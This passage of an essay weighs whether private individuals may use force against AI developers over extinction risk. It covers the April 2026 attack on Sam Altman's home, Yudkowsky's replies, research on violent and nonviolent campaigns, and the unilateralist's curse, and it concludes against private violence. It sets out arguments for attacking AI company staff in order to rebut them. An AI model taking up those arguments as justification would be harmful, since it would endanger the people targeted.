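If a project were weeks from completion, a judge might find the harm imminent and let a jury hear a necessity defence. But the protesters would have to show that the project was that close, and outsiders rarely have such evidence. They would also have to show that a sit-in could help prevent the harm.

Most of the other measures are too slow by then. Kaufmyn's case took sixteen months from the blockade to the verdict, and Taylor waited nearly five years to learn that he could present his defence. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a sixteen-month lawsuit filed in December 2026 would end a month after that. Boycotts are no faster, since a developer with enough cash can finish the project before it needs the lost revenue.

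Insiders can act more quickly, but their power changes as the work goes on. An engineer who refuses to help design a training run may delay it, but if she resigns after it has finished, the company keeps everything she built. Her information is most valuable near the end, when she may be one of the few people who have seen the final tests. So a late resignation does the most good if she also tells a regulator what she knows and the regulator already has the power to act on it.

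Someone who thinks the risk is one percent and the danger is years away therefore has good reason to start with the slow measures now, especially campaigning for that power. If the evidence later shows that the project is safe, she can drop the campaign, and the regulator need never use the power.

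## May private persons use force on their own estimate?

A petition, a lawsuit and a short sit-in all leave the final decision to somebody else, and a developer can ignore most of them. Some critics think people who warn about AI contradict themselves by using only these methods, because anyone who really believed that a company had a ten percent chance of killing everyone would do more than petition.

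### The charge

Most people accept that a bystander may use force to stop a gunman who is about to shoot into a crowd. An AI project with a ten percent chance of killing everyone if completed would cause 800 million deaths on average, far more than any gunman. Critics argue that anyone who believes that figure should therefore approve of force against the people running the project. Since almost nobody who gives such figures does approve, the critics conclude that these people either don't mean what they say or hold a belief that endangers others.

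Refusing to use violence is weak evidence that people don't believe their own warnings of catastrophe. Many vegans think factory farming is a moral catastrophe, and many opponents of abortion think it kills children. A few people in both groups have turned to violence, but hardly anyone concludes that the rest are lying. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who feared after 1945 that nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them. They worked for agreements to limit that spread, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were worried.

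These examples show that people can sincerely believe in a great danger and remain peaceful, but not that remaining peaceful is consistent with their principles. The alleged inconsistency is the more interesting part of the charge, and answering it requires finding the mistake in the inference from "this project threatens everyone" to "I may attack the people who run it".

Yudkowsky also describes a cruder version, in which people reason that because a belief in extinction risk could justify violence, it must be false. But whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how it works, and what a frightened person might do about the risk isn't evidence either way.

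### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, and prosecutors allege that he targeted Altman and threatened OpenAI's headquarters. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer said that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and that a mental health crisis explained his actions. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

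PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The group said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI also condemned the violence. In a statement carried by KRDO, an American broadcaster, OpenAI said that democracy has no place for violence against anyone, whichever side of the debate they are on.

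*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes how some Silicon Valley figures blamed AI's critics for inspiring the attack. Yudkowsky replies that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, which they do, but that nobody can guarantee how every disturbed person who hears a warning will behave. If the risk that one of them might turn violent were a reason for silence, people couldn't openly discuss any serious danger, including pandemics and nuclear war.

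That seems right about honest estimates of risk, but people still choose how to give warnings. Saying that a project has a ten percent chance of causing a catastrophe is different from calling its staff murderers or telling an audience that legal methods are hopeless. People who say that a true believer would attack an AI company also have some responsibility, because a true believer may hear them. Yudkowsky complains that some supporters of faster AI development have made such remarks as taunts, though he adds that others on that side objected.

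### Would an attack stop anything?

Yudkowsky argues that his critics wrongly assume violence would work. A bystander who stops the gunman saves the crowd, but a person who attacks one AI executive leaves every other developer at work. He makes this point in his remark about cancer and puppies, and the arithmetic of replacement supports it. He suggests asking a critic to imagine a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company, and whether they would then conclude that nobody would ever build superintelligence.

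He contrasts AI with causes in which a small success is worth something by itself. Preventing one coal plant, for example, leaves the world slightly cooler, but he thinks shutting down a small part of AI research only postpones the same outcome.

The contrast explains why he considers violence useless, but it also shows the limits of the reply. If ineffectiveness were the only objection to private violence, someone who could prevent a little warming by attacking a coal plant's managers would have a reason to do so. Most people think such an attack would be wrong even if it lowered emissions. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes this point about the attacks on Altman, calling them contrary to the group's aims but, "more to the point", morally wrong.

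### How an attack could make things worse

A forum essay, *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, lists almost twenty ways violence could increase the danger from AI. Many involve secrecy. A company that fears attacks may classify its research, cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as security threats, though those employees are often the first to notice problems. Governments may move decisions about AI from open hearings to defence agencies. Frightened executives may also hurry, hoping that a technological lead will make them safer.

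Violence would harm peaceful campaigners too. Politicians may cancel meetings with anyone connected to the cause, and careful researchers may avoid a field with a reputation for extremism. The essay also argues that China's government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with a movement associated with such violence. Many of the people most worried about AI consider an international halt the most useful measure, but it needs China's agreement, so violence could rule it out.

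Nobody has measured most of these effects, and the list includes none that point the other way. The essay's author said he had asked two AI systems to find mistakes in it but had not tried to make the best case for the opposing view, because he feared it would be quoted out of context. One reader observed that supporters of violence were unlikely to come forward to correct him. Another thought a violent group might split off without damaging the mainstream's reputation, as radical environmentalists mostly have.

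Some evidence supports each side of that disagreement. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that nonviolent protests moved nearby voters towards the Democrats, who were more favourable to civil rights. He isolated the effect of violence by using rainfall in April 1968, which kept some people at home after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

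But Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in online experiments that when one group in a movement used radical tactics, people could become more supportive of a moderate group because it looked reasonable by comparison. Participants read short descriptions of groups and said how they felt, which is very different from voting after a real attack. The effect also requires the public to see the moderates as separate, but after April 2026, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist because of his 34 messages.

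### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often resembles the main finding of *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They classified 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory as mainly violent or nonviolent. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim and clearly contributed to that result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

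Their explanation is that more people will join a nonviolent campaign than a violent one. Old people, parents and those with jobs to lose can take part in a strike or march, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours. When enough people withdraw their cooperation, a government can't function.

Critics ask whether nonviolent campaigners choose easier opponents. Suppose, with invented figures, that any campaign succeeds 70 percent of the time against a weak government and 10 percent of the time against a strong one, whatever its methods. If 70 percent of nonviolent campaigns but only 25 percent of violent ones face weak governments, their success rates will be 52 and 25 percent. This is almost exactly the gap Chenoweth and Stephan found, even though violence makes no difference in this example. The advantage remained when they controlled for the type of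 government and the power of the state, but people may also judge a government's weakness by signs that no dataset records.

Another problem is that many campaigns classified as "nonviolent" included riots. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) studied 103 non-democracies and found that riots made political liberalisation more likely. Small nonviolent campaigns that failed early may also be missing from the records. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suspected a wider bias, since victorious revolutionaries like to play down their violence, governments like to call violence useless, and few academics want to publish a paper saying it works.

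Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones, but less often than they used to. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) found that when an armed group pursued the same cause as a nonviolent campaign, it had no consistent direct effect on the outcome, but fewer people joined the nonviolent campaign.

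These studies cover campaigns rather than lone attackers, and none of the campaigns aimed to regulate an industry. The closest comparison may be Max Abrahms' *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), which examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. They achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy aims, and those that mostly attacked civilians did worst. These groups had members, money and years to pursue their aims, so a single attacker's prospects are presumably worse. The research gives good reason to expect an attack on an AI company to fail politically, though it can't show that every such attack would.

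### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky's moral objection to private violence is that it is unpredictable. In a well-functioning country, lawful force comes from a few known sources that follow public rules. Someone who pays her taxes knows that the tax office won't send armed men to her house. He admits that the rules can be unjust, but thinks people are still much better off if they can learn the rules and avoid punishment by obeying them.

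This is why he can support a treaty that states enforce, even by military force as a last resort, while opposing attacks by private persons. Under a treaty, Altman would know what he may not build and what would happen if he built it. He can't know which of several million strangers considers his company dangerous enough to attack, or what would satisfy that person. Resigning might not help, since another attacker could blame him for what he had already done.

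Supporters of private force would also have trouble writing a rule they could accept. Suppose anyone who put the risk of extinction from AI at ten percent or more were allowed to attack the people who build it. In the AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of researchers gave at least that figure, so about half of them would be allowed to attack their colleagues. As with blockades, people on the other side could claim the same right and attack those who campaign for a pause. In 1689, John Locke gave a similar reason for having governments. He argued that when everyone enforces the law of nature for themselves, they judge their own cases with too much passion and punish too harshly.

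A reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always act predictably. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because the king was violating established norms and Parliament was defending them. States also make exceptions to their own rules, for example when prosecutors decide whom to charge. The philosopher Cécile Fabre (2008) has likewise argued that a war can be just even if no legitimate authority declares it, because the right to self-defense belongs to individuals first.

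The objection refutes the view that force is right when a state uses it and wrong otherwise, but it does little to justify a private attack. Parliament was a long-established assembly that decided by debate and vote, and even its members disagreed about whether to fight. Fabre drops one condition for a just war but keeps others, such as necessity and proportionality. In a country with courts and elections, a person who attacks an AI company usually had a peaceful way to be heard.

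The objection is more serious if a state runs the dangerous project itself, or protects it and silences critics, because that state's laws then don't protect the rest of the world from the project. Even then, another state or an alliance could respond under rules announced beforehand, and a lone attacker would still be imposing his own estimate on everyone.

The law lets private people use force in some emergencies, including the gunman case that the charge started from. In that case, anyone present can see the gun, the police can't arrive in time, and the force will end the threat. A court can later check all this against a public standard. An AI company's work, by contrast, is lawful, experts' estimates of its danger differ by orders of magnitude, and a regulator usually has months or years to act.

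### Thinking oneself the exception

Someone who accepts all of this as a general rule but thinks their own case is the rare exception shares that belief with most people who have committed private political violence. Those people acted for incompatible causes, so many of them must have been wrong.

An example with invented figures shows why feeling sure is poor evidence. Suppose that political violence is justified in one percent of the cases where people seriously consider it. A thoughtful person recognises 90 percent of these cases, and wrongly thinks violence is justified in only 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 cases, she will correctly conclude that violence is justified in 90 and wrongly conclude it in 495. So when she is convinced that violence is justified, she is right only about 15 percent of the time, even though her judgment is quite good. Most people who reach that point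 are also frightened or angry, and some are ill, so their judgment is probably worse than hers.

In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for this kind of mistake. People evolved to find moral reasons for doing what would give them power or status, and they sincerely believe those reasons. He concluded that even someone who judges actions only by their consequences should follow firm rules against certain acts, because a person who breaks such a rule for the greater good has usually misjudged the good.

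There do seem to be exceptions. In 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser tried to kill Hitler and failed, and many Germans now honour him for it. But Germany had abolished free elections and independent courts, and Hitler had already started a war. These facts were public, and the case for killing Hitler didn't depend on a disputed forecast about what a machine might do. Elser's attempt killed eight people, including a waitress, so even this example shows how badly private violence can go wrong.

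### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each person's judgment is good, a large group is likely to include somebody who gets it wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone. The members might be scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, or countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. If every member acts on their own judgment, whoever has the most favourable opinion of the act determines whether it happens.

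Suppose an attack would be unjustified, and twenty people each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent. The chance that at least one of them attacks is therefore 64 percent.

| Chance that each person misjudges | 1 person | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
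| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If 100,000 people worry about AI, the chance that at least one of them wrongly decides to attack stays below ten percent only if each has less than about a one in a million chance of making that mistake. No movement can expect its followers to be that reliable, so it makes sense for its leaders to reject violence outright instead of asking each follower to weigh the arguments.

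A vote would remove almost all of this danger. If the same twenty people acted only when at least eleven agreed, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 64 percent to about one in two billion. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which individuals defer to what the group would decide, whether by discussing the matter, voting or leaving it to an existing institution. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask why nineteen people with similar evidence haven't acted. The most likely explanation is that her estimate is too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the object is worth.

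A vote can block a justified act. If each of the twenty has a 60 percent chance of recognising that the act is justified, it will fail to win a majority about a quarter of the time. If they each decided separately, at least one of them would almost certainly recognise it and act. The example also assumes that people make independent mistakes. People who worry about AI often read the same essays, and a vote wouldn't catch an error they all shared. They would need to consult people outside their circle, which a legislature or court makes them do.

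The unilateralist's curse applies to developers too. If twenty companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would build it is 64 percent. Critics of AI companies can fairly say that the companies are the unilateralists. This is a strong argument for taking the decision away from individual companies, but not for giving it to individual attackers, who would add their own errors to those of the developers.

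### If an attack could work

Several of these replies depend on facts that could be different. One could imagine a case in which a single irreplaceable project was about to cause a catastrophe, an attack would certainly stop it, and nobody would take revenge on peaceful campaigners. The table sorts the replies by whether they would still apply in that case.

| Reply | Does it hold however high the risk is? | What facts does it depend on? |
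|---|---|---|
| Others would carry on the work | yes, if nothing is gained by the delay | many capable developers, with people and money ready to replace those who stop |
| Violence would backfire | mostly, and backfire does more harm if the risk is high | how companies, governments and the public react |
| Private force is unpredictable | yes, as an objection to a general permission | law that works well enough to offer an alternative |
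| People who think they are the exception are usually wrong | yes, because their estimate is part of what is in doubt | how rare real exceptions are and how well people recognise them |
| The unilateralist's curse | yes, for the same reason | many people able to act alone, whose errors differ |
| The victims may have done nothing to lose their rights | clearest if the risk is low, disputed if it is high | who would be hurt, and what makes someone liable to defensive harm |

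Yudkowsky's argument about effectiveness would fail in the philosopher's case, which involves a single irreplaceable project. But that is the easiest kind of project for a government to halt, and an attack is unnecessary if a court order would close it. Private force could be necessary only if the authorities knew of the danger and refused to act, or if there was no time to tell them.

The attacker would also have to know that he was in such a case. If the evidence were so clear that no reasonable person could doubt it, the developer's own staff and their government would have every reason to stop the project, since the catastrophe would kill them too. If only the attacker is convinced, he has the most reason to distrust his estimate, and he should suspect that he is the one in twenty who has misjudged the evidence.

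Someone who estimates that the risk is high can therefore agree with the critics that force would be permissible in the philosopher's case, and still hold that no private person should act on the belief that they are in that case. She can hold this without lowering her estimate or understating the danger. Her position also commits her to supporting measures that could work, such as giving a regulator the power to order a halt, and critics who want to test her sincerity can ask what she has done to support them.
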